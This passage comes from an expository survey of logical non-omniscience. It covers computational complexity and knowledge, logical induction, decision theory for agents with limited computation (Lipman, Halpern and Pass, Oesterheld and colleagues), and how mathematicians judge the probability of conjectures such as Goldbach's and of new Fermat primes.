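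Deciding whether credences are coherent is also in NP, because coherent credences always have a short certificate. For n sentences, we never need to put weight on more than n + 1 rows of the truth table. For example, suppose a person's credences are 0.6 in p, 0.6 in q and 0.3 in "p and q". These are coherent because we can give weight 0.3 to the row where both p and q are true, 0.3 to each row where only one is true, and 0.1 to the row where neither is. If she lowers her credence in "p and q" to 0.1, no weights will work, since "p or q" would need a probability of 1.1.

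If a reasoner's credences are incoherent, there is a Dutch book that guarantees her a loss. But to be sure that a set of bets is a Dutch book, a bookie has to know that she would lose money in every row of the truth table, and there may be 2¹³⁸ rows. The classical argument for coherence therefore assumes bookies with unlimited computing power.

### Inferences not worth making

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View*, also published in 1986, gives a reason not to draw some consequences even when they are easy to draw. From "it is raining" one can infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and infinitely many similar statements. Each inference takes almost no effort, but storing the results would fill one's memory with useless beliefs. Harman proposed the principle that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. He also pointed out that logic doesn't determine what we should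 infer. If someone's beliefs entail something absurd, she may do better to give up one of them than to accept the absurdity.

Harman saw a similar problem with storing probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian wants to be ready to update on any combination of thirty pieces of evidence, each of which may turn out true or false. In general she needs a probability for her hypothesis together with each of the 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion probabilities. She may need far fewer if she assumes that many of the pieces are independent, but then she has to know which ones.

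### Knowledge that has to be computed

If an agent need not store every consequence, we could say that she knows whatever she can work out when asked. Rohit Parikh took this approach in 1987, some years before others developed algorithmic knowledge. He describes a conversation in which a man can't say offhand what the factors of 143 are. The questioner asks him whether 11 is prime, whether 13 is prime, and what 11 times 13 is. The man can then factor 143, although nobody has told him anything. Parikh's explanation is that what a person knows depends on how much computing she has done or has time to do.

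Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test for omniscience based on computational complexity. In the 2006 version, an agent Alice in a logic of knowledge avoids omniscience only if, for every theorem of the form "Alice knows F", F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed power of the theorem's length. A 2009 version requires that a program be able to find the proof in polynomial time.

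Standard epistemic logic almost certainly fails this test. If F is a tautology, "Alice knows F" is a theorem barely longer than F. The logic would therefore pass only if every tautology had a reasonably short proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on complexity explains, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that a proof system with this property exists only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

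Artemov and Kuznets show that justification logic passes their test for avoiding logical omniscience. Sentences in this logic have the form "t is Alice's justification for F", where t records the axioms and steps that lead to F. If F has only long proofs, t is long as well, so the length of the sentence reflects the work needed to derive F. But this doesn't limit how much Alice knows, because every theorem still has some justification t, and the logic doesn't distinguish the justifications she has time to work out from those she doesn't.

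The length of a proof also depends on the rules of inference. If we put n + 1 pigeons into n holes, two must share a hole, and for each n we can write this as a tautology. Resolution, which many automated theorem provers use, needs proofs of these tautologies that grow exponentially with n, while ordinary textbook systems have proofs of polynomial length. A person sees why the claim is true without trying any arrangements, which supports Cherniak's view that different kinds of agent find different inferences easy.

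### Aaronson's case for complexity theory

Computer scientists usually study the difficulty of whole families of questions. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011, published in a collection in 2013), Aaronson argues that philosophers should do the same when they think about omniscience. His main example comes from Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by calculating 40² − 3², but few can quickly find the prime factors of 1591. Both answers contain the same information, so it is hard to say whether people who can do only the first know it.

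Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer often means having a method that answers all questions of that type in a reasonable time. Schoolchildren learn to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. On an ordinary computer, the number of steps the fastest known method takes to factor an n-digit number grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n. A person can therefore know how to multiply large numbers without knowing how to factor them.

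This also helps with the argument about the 200-line proof, in which easy steps add up to omniscience. Requiring an agent to combine its abilities doesn't make it omniscient. If Alice can compute two functions efficiently, we may require that she can also compute one and then apply the other to the result. A method that takes n² steps, applied to an output of length n², takes n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few basic functions and rules for combining them that generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. These include addition and multiplication but not exponentiation, because its result may have too many digits to write down in polynomial time. An agent can have every ability that these rules generate from the basic ones and still be unable to factor large numbers, assuming that no fast method exists.

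Aaronson discusses several objections to his proposal. If an agent already has every efficient ability, the proposal needs a further account of how she could learn a new method. It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but easy if it ends in 0, so whether someone can answer for 432,150 depends on whether she notices the last digit. A single question also has no rate of growth. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial because the number is fixed. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has solved the problem of omniscience only in the limiting case where the questions grow without bound, and he doubts that a satisfactory general account need exist.

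### Is polynomial time the right boundary?

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is the convention of equating feasible problems with polynomial-time ones. It gives absurd results for some imaginable methods. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input of n symbols counts as feasible, though it needs more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for an input of two symbols. A method that takes 2 to the power of n/1,000,000 steps counts as infeasible, though by this formula it needs only two steps for an input of a million symbols. Aaronson replies that such methods rarely turn up in practice, but he admits that nobody has explained why.

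The usual classification also depends on the hardest inputs of each size, so it may mislead us about typical ones. It is based on ordinary computers, but a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. Polynomial time is probably too generous a limit for people. A polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime has existed since the early 2000s, but few people could carry it out in their heads.

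The great advantage of drawing the line between polynomial and exponential growth is that it doesn't depend on the details of the computer. It also avoids a difficulty in saying which single tasks are feasible. If you can count to some number, it seems that you can count to the next, and repeating this step leads to numbers nobody could count to. No such argument takes us from polynomial to exponential growth, because we can keep raising the power from n² to n³ to n⁴ forever without reaching 2ⁿ. But the boundary is sharp only because it applies to growth rates, so we can't use it to judge whether a single task is feasible, as Cherniak wanted to do.

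### Who has limited time in logical induction?

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls Aaronson's case compelling and applies the limit to the traders. A trader must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The reasoner's credences need only be computable, so there is no set limit on how long it may take to compute them.

Even with their limited time, traders can work out the nth digit of π on day n, because known methods compute the first n digits in a number of steps polynomial in n. A logical inductor must therefore learn to give the correct value of the nth digit a credence close to 1 by day n. A credence of 1/10 is appropriate for harder lists, such as the 2ⁿth digits, if no trader can predict those by day n. The 1,024th digit is on both lists, but the first list concerns it on day 1,024 and the second on day 10, so Aaronson's problem about families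 is less serious here. We would hope for a credence near 1/10 on day 10 and near 1 by day 1,024, although the criterion doesn't guarantee either for a single digit.

A logical inductor cannot be held to the same time limit as the traders. Consider again the sentence "on day n, the reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 0.8", and suppose the reasoner computes its credences in polynomial time. A trader can then run the same computation to find the credence. If it is below 0.8, the sentence is true, and the trader buys a share for less than 80 cents that will pay $1. Otherwise the sentence is false, and the trader sells a worthless share for at least 80 cents. Either way the trader gains at least 20 cents. By waiting until each bet is settled before making another, it keeps its possible losses below a dollar while its winnings grow without limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

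The same paper says that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, which could use slower traders instead. But the same argument would apply to them, so the reasoner must always be able to do computations that its critics can't. Human reasoners rarely can, because their critics are usually people with similar abilities. Logical induction is therefore better understood as a standard defined by limited critics than as a description of a limited reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently.

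Cherniak expects an agent to make some useful inferences now, whereas a logical inductor may make none for the first million days. In the long run, though, it must learn every pattern that a trader could exploit, including those that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to find. Harman's advice to avoid cluttering the mind with trivialities has no role either. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about", so it can't skip a sentence for being too trivial.

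Suppose a fast program lists theorems whose shortest proofs become enormously long. A logical inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n must still approach 1 as n grows. If the inductor counted as knowing those theorems, it would be logically omniscient by Artemov and Kuznets's test. But it has only noticed that everything on the list so far has turned out to be true, and a reasoner with limited time can reasonably become confident that way without a proof.

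## How can decisions be modelled when the agent has not worked out the consequences?

Under the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known axioms in 1954. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he admitted that it goes wrong when someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires her to compute the digit, even if this costs more than she could win. He asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to a paradox. He suspected a paradox but could not prove it. Hacking quotes the question at the start of his reply, which introduces personal possibilities.

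### Deciding how to decide

Adding the cost of thinking to the theory can lead to an infinite regress. If computing the digit costs $3, and knowing it would improve the bet by only $1, the bettor should not compute it. But she may not know what the computation will cost, and finding out takes thought. She then has to decide whether that thought is worthwhile, which takes more thought, and so on.

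Economists had long known about this regress when Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argued that it is harmless. In a version of his example, someone can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She could first test the number on her calculator, so her list of options should include doing that. But she may not know whether her calculator can do this, so she might buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Each option she adds makes her uncertain about something new, which gives her further options.

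Lipman looked for a list of options, O, that already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. If U(O) is that uncertainty, and D(U(O)) is the list of options she has once we include every way of resolving it, then O = D(U(O)). Mathematicians call such a list a fixed point. The economist builds the list to predict her choice, and she doesn't have to think through the levels herself.

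Adding levels one after another forever is not enough, because the agent could follow a procedure that performs a computation from the first level, then one that first appears at the second level, then one that first appears at the third, and so on. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level. Lipman therefore continued past the finite levels using the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proved that the list eventually stops growing if there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Without a limit, there would always be more computations than the agent's set of states could describe, for the same reason that a set always has more subsets than members.

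Once the list is complete, Lipman assumes that she chooses whatever looks best to her. The list already includes every way of choosing a procedure, so nobody can object that she might have chosen her procedure badly. This removes the apparent inconsistency in describing a limited agent as choosing optimally. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and it takes her perceptions as given, so it can't predict whether she will take the $100. That depends on how likely she thinks it is that the number is prime. Lipman called the origin of these perceptions an important and difficult problem, and expected them to depend on how the options are presented. A player with 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the first is worse than the second, but may not notice if the better one is in row 20,000.

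### Impossible states revealed by choices

Economists usually infer a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, proposed to infer from them the logically impossible states she considers as well. He imagined offering someone either $100 or a box that contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. In Savage's theory, an option is a list of what it pays in each possible state. If the digit is not 1, the box pays $200 in every possible state, so the theory predicts that she will take the box.

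Some logics of knowledge include impossible states, and we could add them to Savage's theory without changing the rest of it. Lipman objected that Savage's axioms would then require the agent to have sensible preferences assuming that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a. He preferred to start with only the possible states and examine how the agent's choices change when she receives consistent information.

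Two sets of information are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible states. In Lipman's terms, she recognises the equivalence if she would also make the same choices after receiving either. One set is at least as informative to her as another if she recognises the two as equivalent, or if she recognises that adding the second to the first makes no difference. His main axioms are:

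- After receiving any information, she ranks the options in an order that a utility function can represent.
- If a first set of information is at least as informative to her as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as informative as the third.
- A set of information is at least as informative as a second set exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in the second set taken alone.

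Lipman assumed finitely many possible states and finitely many different rankings, and proved that these axioms hold for anyone who maximises expected utility over the possible states plus some impossible ones. The converse holds if the language contains a contradiction. It also holds if, roughly, whenever the agent recognises her information as a complete description of a single state, she cares only about each option's outcome in that state.

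His smallest language has three statements, "p", "not p" and "p or not p". Let p be "it will rain tomorrow". There are two possible states, rain and no rain, and "p or not p" is true in both. Suppose someone can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and a sure $40. With no information she takes the $40, but if we tell her "p or not p", she takes the ticket. Expected utility over the two possible states can't explain the change, because "p or not p" rules out neither state.

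Suppose she does see that "p or not p" adds nothing once she knows p, or once she knows not p. Then none of the three statements can be true in any state that makes her hesitate at the start. The following weights explain her choices if she values money in proportion to its amount.

| State | Weight | Ticket pays | Sure option pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/3 | $100 | $40 |
| No rain | 1/3 | $0 | $40 |
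| None of the three statements is true | 1/3 | $0 | $40 |

At first the ticket is worth $33.33 to her, so she takes the $40. When she hears "p or not p", she discards the last row and the ticket becomes worth $50. Nobody makes this mistake about rain, but people do make it about tautologies that are harder to recognise. Her choices don't determine the weights. She would make the same choices if the impossible state had weight 1/2 and she expected the sure option to pay only $20 there.

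The second axiom excludes an important kind of limited reasoner: someone who has time for only one step, and so may be able to get from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C. Lipman acknowledged this. His theory therefore covers people who fail to see a connection but not people who run out of time, although Savage's question was about the cost of thinking. Lipman suggested that economists might later infer this cost from how much more carefully people distinguish states when more is at stake.

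Another limitation is that the theory still describes options as lists of payments in the possible states, so it treats the box and $200 in cash as the same option. Someone who takes $100 instead of the box would surely take $200 in cash instead of $100, but the theory can't represent both choices. Lipman proposed to deal with this in later work by letting an option's payments depend on statements instead of states.

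### Putting a price on computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) includes the cost of thinking in the agent's payoff. In its first example, a player sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. She wins $2 if she is right and loses $1,000 if she is wrong, but she can also pass and receive $1. Under ordinary game theory, she should work out the answer, however long the number is. If testing the number costs her 30 cents, she should still do so, since she keeps $1.70. If it costs $5, she should pass.

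She could also guess without testing. A random odd number with 100 binary digits has about a 3% chance of being prime, so always answering "composite" would lose her about $27 on average. (Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, a blind guess of "composite" earns more on average than passing.)

In Halpern and Pass's model, each player chooses a program instead of an action. Each program has a complexity, which can depend on its input and might measure its running time, its memory use or the difficulty of switching to it. A player's utility depends on the resulting actions and on these complexities. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by being the only one to switch programs.

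Some standard theorems then fail. In rock-paper-scissors, the only ordinary equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose a player loses 2 points for using a program that randomises and 1 point for using one that always makes the same move. A player who randomises could cut this penalty to 1 point by always playing the move that beats her opponent's most likely move, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if neither randomises, at least one would do better by changing her move, so there is no equilibrium.

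Counting memory use against a player's payoff can also explain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. If they play a known number of times, the only ordinary equilibrium is to defect every time. Suppose instead that both play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A player could gain 2 by defecting in the final round, but only by keeping track of the rounds. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value each round and there are 50 rounds, that gain is worth only about 0.01 at the start. She does better to keep cooperating if the memory needed to track the rounds lowers her payoff by slightly more than that.

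However, if we can choose the penalties freely, we can explain any behaviour that a program could produce. Halpern and Pass admit this, but reply that people really do keep using poor strategies because switching is a nuisance, and that simple penalties for memory or randomness already explain a good deal. They also stop Savage's regress by assuming that players know the best program from experience, so they don't penalise players for finding it.

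Another difficulty with the primality example is that, if the number is prime, the best program prints "prime" without calculating anything. To avoid this, the agent must choose her program before seeing the number, or we must represent her ignorance in some other way. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, added impossible states, in which a composite number is prime or a program stops sooner than it really would. The agent's probabilities over these states represent her beliefs about how accurate and fast each program is.

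Their version of the game pays $1,000 for a right answer, takes $1,000 for a wrong one and pays $1 for passing. They expect many people to pass unless the number is simple. But only about 1 in 27 numbers below 2⁴⁰ is prime, so someone who thought the number had been picked at random from that range would expect to win about $925 by saying "not prime". Passing makes sense only if she suspects that someone picked the number to trick her or doesn't know how rare primes are. Whether she should pass therefore depends largely on her probabilities, and the theory doesn't specify which probabilities are reasonable.

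*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* also gives a simple explanation of why people put too much weight on first impressions. Suppose someone has to guess a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and each signal she reads is right with probability 0.8. A correct guess gives her a utility of 1, and each signal she reads reduces her utility by 0.03. If she follows the majority, three signals make her right 89.6% of the time, so her expected utility is 0.896 − 0.09 = 0.806. Five signals make her right 94.2% of the time, but her expected utility falls to 0.792. If she has to fix the number of signals in advance, she should read three and ignore any that come later.

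The same approach can assign a value to mathematical information. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret number from 1 to 1,000, locked in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The first 20 digits of the combination give no information about the secret number, so the usual calculation assigns them no value. But they reduce the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, which greatly helps anyone who has to pay for each attempt.

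The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that Halpern and Pass still use probabilities to represent the results of unfinished computations, although a limited reasoner's estimates can't be expected to obey the probability axioms. Impossible states answer part of this objection, since they allow an agent to be wrong about mathematics. But the agent must still have a probability for every state and find the program with the highest expected utility, and the model doesn't count the computation this takes.

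### Following advice that keeps its promises

One could instead leave the choice of program to a designer, an idea Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They built on Good's distinction between perfect rationality and a second type that concerns how to deliberate. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. However, such a program is generally hard to find, and the designer has limited resources too.

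In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) set aside single decisions and asked what an agent should learn from an endless series of them. Their work was partly inspired by logical induction. In each round, the agent estimates its reward in advance, chooses from a finite set of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward in each round. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the promised reward is higher than the agent's estimate.

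Oesterheld and colleagues call her a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates are not higher on average than her rewards.
- If she rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, she must also test it infinitely often by choosing what it recommends. In these tests, its rewards must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

The second condition applies to every hypothesis in some chosen class, usually those that a program can compute within a given time limit.

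Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. The reward always matches the promise, so she can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on her estimate is at least 0.6. Since her estimates can't exceed her rewards on average, she must earn at least 0.6 on average. If she can't predict the digits, they pay only about 0.5, so she has to take the sure payment in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9, the rewards will fall about 40 short of its promises after 100 tests, so she has grounds to keep rejecting it.

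If the sure payment is only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 does slightly better than its promise in an average test. The agent can't keep rejecting it, so she must learn to bet on the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general theorem about pseudorandom lotteries, whose payments are fixed but look random. If the average payment in each round is easy to compute, and no method within the agent's time limit can pick out rounds where the lottery pays more or less than this, then in the long run she earns at least the lottery's average payment. The lottery must look random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, because otherwise she could test a good hypothesis only in rounds where it was going to fail.

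To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that keeps overpromising therefore runs out of money. But each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can always try again eventually. On day n, for example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid out per day shrinks towards zero, so the allowances don't distort the agent's estimates in the long run.

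Like a logical inductor, the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses she tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could avoid being tested by predicting her choice and recommending a different one. She needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like, provided it is quick to compute.

### Why not use a logical inductor's credences?

Oesterheld and colleagues report that the seemingly simpler approach of taking credences from a logical inductor and maximising expected utility fails, because it is hard to say what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Scott Garrabrant had pointed this out in 2017. An inductor learns from sentences that turn out to be true or false, but nothing reveals how much utility the agent would have got from an option she didn't take. Choosing at random some of the time would help, but neither Garrabrant nor Oesterheld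 and colleagues think a theory of rationality should require this. Oesterheld and colleagues instead require the agent to test hypotheses, which gives her evidence about options she would otherwise avoid.

A theory of this kind must also cover options whose rewards depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option she was going to choose and see that the other was better, which is a contradiction. An inductive agent learns that the second option gives 0 whenever she takes it, and settles on the first.

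Other players create the same kind of dependence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a type of result that shows how many outcomes of a game are possible, for two inductive agents who play the same game in every round, each trying to do well only in the present round. A player's security level is the most she can guarantee by sticking to one action. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their security levels, some pair of inductive agents has long-run behaviour as close to that pattern as we like. Neither agent can earn less than her security level on average in the long run.

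If we rescale the prisoner's dilemma above so that payoffs run from 0 to 1, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.8. This is above the security level of 0.2, so two inductive agents can cooperate nearly all the time. In the proof, when a hypothesis recommends defection, the first agent tests it only in rare rounds when the second agent also defects. Defection then gives the first agent 0.2, which falls short of any promised payoff of 0.7 or more. The threat of later punishment plays no part, since neither agent cares about future rounds. But the theorem shows only that such pairs exist, and other pairs can defect almost all the time.

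### Savage's bettor under each theory

Suppose someone must choose once between a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and a sure payoff of 0.6, and gives credence 1/2 to the digit being 1. If she could look up the digit first, she would choose it if it were 1 and take the 0.6 if it were 0, so her expected payoff would be 0.8. Without looking it up, she would do best to take the 0.6, so knowing the digit is worth 0.2 to her.

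| | What the theorist supplies | What it implies for the bettor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipman (1991) | How each option looks to her, including ways of thinking further | She does whatever looks best to her | Where her perceptions come from |
| Lipman (1999) | Her choices after each consistent piece of information | If she takes the 0.6 although the digit is 1, she considers an impossible state | Limited time and the cost of thinking |
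| Halpern and Pass, with Seeman | The cost of each program and her probabilities | She computes the digit only if this costs less than 0.2 | The cost of finding the best program, and why 1/2 is a reasonable credence |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | A class of hypotheses and an endless series of bets | Nothing for one bet, but she learns to take the 0.6 if the digits look random to her | Any single decision, and how long learning takes |

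Halpern and Pass come closest to answering Savage, since they say when the bettor should stop thinking, but they take her credence of 1/2 as given. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why she should eventually treat the digits as even bets, but not what she should do today. They argue that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* identifies a related gap in logical induction, which gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

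The citations among these works don't show economists taking up logical induction. Lipman's papers and those of Halpern and his co-authors appeared before logical induction was published in 2016. Oesterheld and colleagues build on it, but two of them are computer scientists and the third, Abram Demski, worked at MIRI. They cite economists such as Ken Binmore and Ariel Rubinstein on bounded rationality, but neither Lipman nor Halpern and Pass. They leave open whether their criterion could be strengthened to require coherent beliefs, as logical induction does in the limit. They also conjecture that their agents could be built from logical inductors that sometimes choose at random.

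## How do mathematicians judge the probability of a conjecture?

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer doubt that any theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) reports that mathematicians are nevertheless extremely confident the conjecture is true. They are less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function closely tied to the distribution of the primes, though Gowers gives it at least a 90% chance. They would not be very surprised if someone found a much faster way to factor large numbers.

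Judging the probability of a conjecture matters because proofs take a long time to find. A mathematician who wants to derive Q from P may look for a statement R that follows from P and implies Q. She has to guess which candidates for R are true before she spends months on one.

### Pólya's patterns

The mathematician George Pólya collected rules for judging how credible a conjecture is in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). Suppose a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true. A becomes much more credible if B seemed very unlikely in itself, but only a little more credible if B was quite likely anyway. Pólya also held that a conjecture becomes more credible when an analogous one turns out to be true.

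Gowers derives the first two patterns from Bayes' theorem. Since A implies B, P(B | A) = 1, and the theorem becomes

P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)).

The philosopher David Corfield gave an example of how passing a test can raise confidence in a formula, in the comments on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on the n-Category Café blog. You work out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, using its height h and the radii R and r of its two circular ends. You are 50% sure of it. A friend then tells you that setting h = 0 in your formula gives the correct area of the flat ring between the two circles. If you had given probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your credence in it rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. If you had thought a wrong formula would very probably pass too,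 and had given probability 0.45 to the formula being wrong and passing, your credence rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53.

A wrong formula can pass these tests. The correct formula is π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²), but π(R + r)(R − r + h) also gives the right area for the ring, when h = 0, and for a cylinder, when R = r. You already knew the area of the ring, so learning that the formula gives that area raised your credence, which is how Garber treated old evidence.

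Pólya avoided numbers. He thought that his patterns fixed the direction in which a credence should move, while the size of the change depended on the person. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, explains that one of Pólya's reasons for avoiding numbers was a mistake, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes noticed. Astronomers had used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's position. Pólya put the probability of finding a planet there at 1/180 at most, and concluded from Bayes' theorem that nobody could have had a credence above 1/180 in Newton's theory. But someone who already trusted the theory would also have expected to find the planet.

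Pólya's patterns also need to account for how a consequence comes to be known. If a number chosen at random from 1 to 8 is divisible by 4, it is even, and learning that it is even raises the probability that it is divisible by 4 from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is either 2 or 6, which also tells you that it is even, lowers the probability to 0. The computer scientist Judea Pearl thought Pólya had paid too little attention to this problem, and Corfield supports the criticism with a similar example.

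### How much do checked cases count?

Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that this should increase our confidence only slightly, because almost all numbers are far larger than any we can check.

In a simple probability model, instances give even less support to a generalisation. Suppose you draw balls from a bag with an unknown mixture of black and white, replacing each ball, and start by treating every mixture as equally likely. After m white balls and no black ones, the probability that the next n are all white is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). After a million white balls, the probability that the next million are also white is about 1/2, and the probability that every future ball is white is 0. Roger Rosenkrantz accepted that instances alone can't support a mathematical generalisation, but he would have bet on the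 twin prime conjecture at odds of 100 to 1 because number theory gives other reasons to believe it.

Some patterns last a very long time before they fail. Corfield's example is li(x), a standard formula for estimating the number of primes below x. The formula overestimated the count in every case checked, up to 10¹², and there was good evidence that it would do so up to 10³⁰. Yet mathematicians had proved that it underestimates the count somewhere below 10⁴⁰⁰.

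The Mertens conjecture is another example, and in this one a probabilistic argument was a better guide than calculation. Each positive integer has the value 0 if some prime divides it more than once, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that, for every n above 1, the first n values have a sum between −√n and √n. In 1968 I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse treated the +1s and −1s as tosses of a fair coin, and the running total of such tosses is certain to pass √n eventually. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false in 1985, but nobody has found a counterexample, even in a later search up to 10¹⁶.

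Occasionally a few cases are enough to make mathematicians confident in a conjecture. John McKay noticed the number 196,884 in a series that describes the j-function, which comes from nineteenth-century work on elliptic curves. It is 1 more than 196,883, a number associated with the "monster", a huge symmetry group that arose in unrelated work. Colleagues told him he was talking nonsense. But the next number in the series, 21,493,760, is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, and all three are associated with the monster. Corfield thinks three or four such sums made a connection almost certain, though it had seemed wildly improbable at first. Richard Borcherds later explained the connection.

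This is Pólya's first pattern, because the sums would have been an extraordinary coincidence if the two subjects had been unrelated. When Corfield presented the example to non-mathematicians, though, they were unimpressed. They were disappointed that some of the sums use the same number twice, which a mathematician would expect in this area. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on background knowledge that the pattern doesn't supply.

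### Treating the primes as random

The prime number theorem implies that about 1 in ln n of the numbers near n are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the 1930s Harald Cramér proposed predicting the behaviour of the primes by treating each number n as if it were chosen to be prime at random, with probability 1/ln n.

The Fermat numbers, Fₙ = 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, are a simple test case. The first five, F₀ to F₄, are the primes 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. Euler showed in 1732 that F₅ = 641 × 6,700,417, and we now know that all 28 numbers from F₅ to F₃₂ are composite. Should we expect any more Fermat primes?

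Since ln Fₙ is about 0.69 × 2ⁿ, the model gives Fₙ a chance of about 1.44/2ⁿ of being prime, which is 4.5% for F₅ and about 1 in 6 billion for F₃₃. The chance halves each time n goes up by 1, so the expected number of primes from F₃₃ onwards is twice the chance for F₃₃, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Fermat numbers are all odd, which doubles the expected number to 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, consider two other special properties of Fermat numbers. From F₂ onwards, every prime factor of Fₙ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2^(n+2). For F₅ this divisor is 128, and the factor 641 equals 5 × 128 + 1. Fermat numbers therefore have no small prime factors, which should make them more likely to be prime. However, the primes that can divide Fermat numbers seem to do so unusually often. Boklan and Conway conclude that the two effects nearly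 cancel. They put the chance that Fₙ is prime at no more than about 4/2ⁿ, so the expected number of new Fermat primes is at most 1/2³⁰, just under a billionth.

New Fermat primes do seem very unlikely, but their figure of a billionth is less convincing, because it depends heavily on which numbers they compare Fermat primes with. They count the numbers of roughly the size of Fₙ whose prime factors all have the required form, then ask how many of these are primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 2^(2n), as Fₙ does. But they impose the remainder condition only on the primes, not on all the numbers they count. If they dropped it, their own estimates would imply that more than half of the numbers with suitable factors are prime, which is hard to reconcile with 28 composite Fermat numbers in a row. They also acknowledge that a higher power of 2 would have given a smaller bound.

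Random models of the primes predict that, on average, an even number divisible by 3 is the sum of two primes in roughly twice as many ways as an even number of similar size that isn't. This is because n − p can't be a multiple of 3 if n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3. If n isn't a multiple of 3, n − p is a multiple of 3 for about half of all primes p. The effect is visible even among small numbers, since 96 is the sum of two primes in seven ways and 98 in only three. Gowers considers the close match between such predictions and the actual counts far better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than the absence of a counterexample. A precise prediction can fail in many more ways than the prediction that at least one sum exists.

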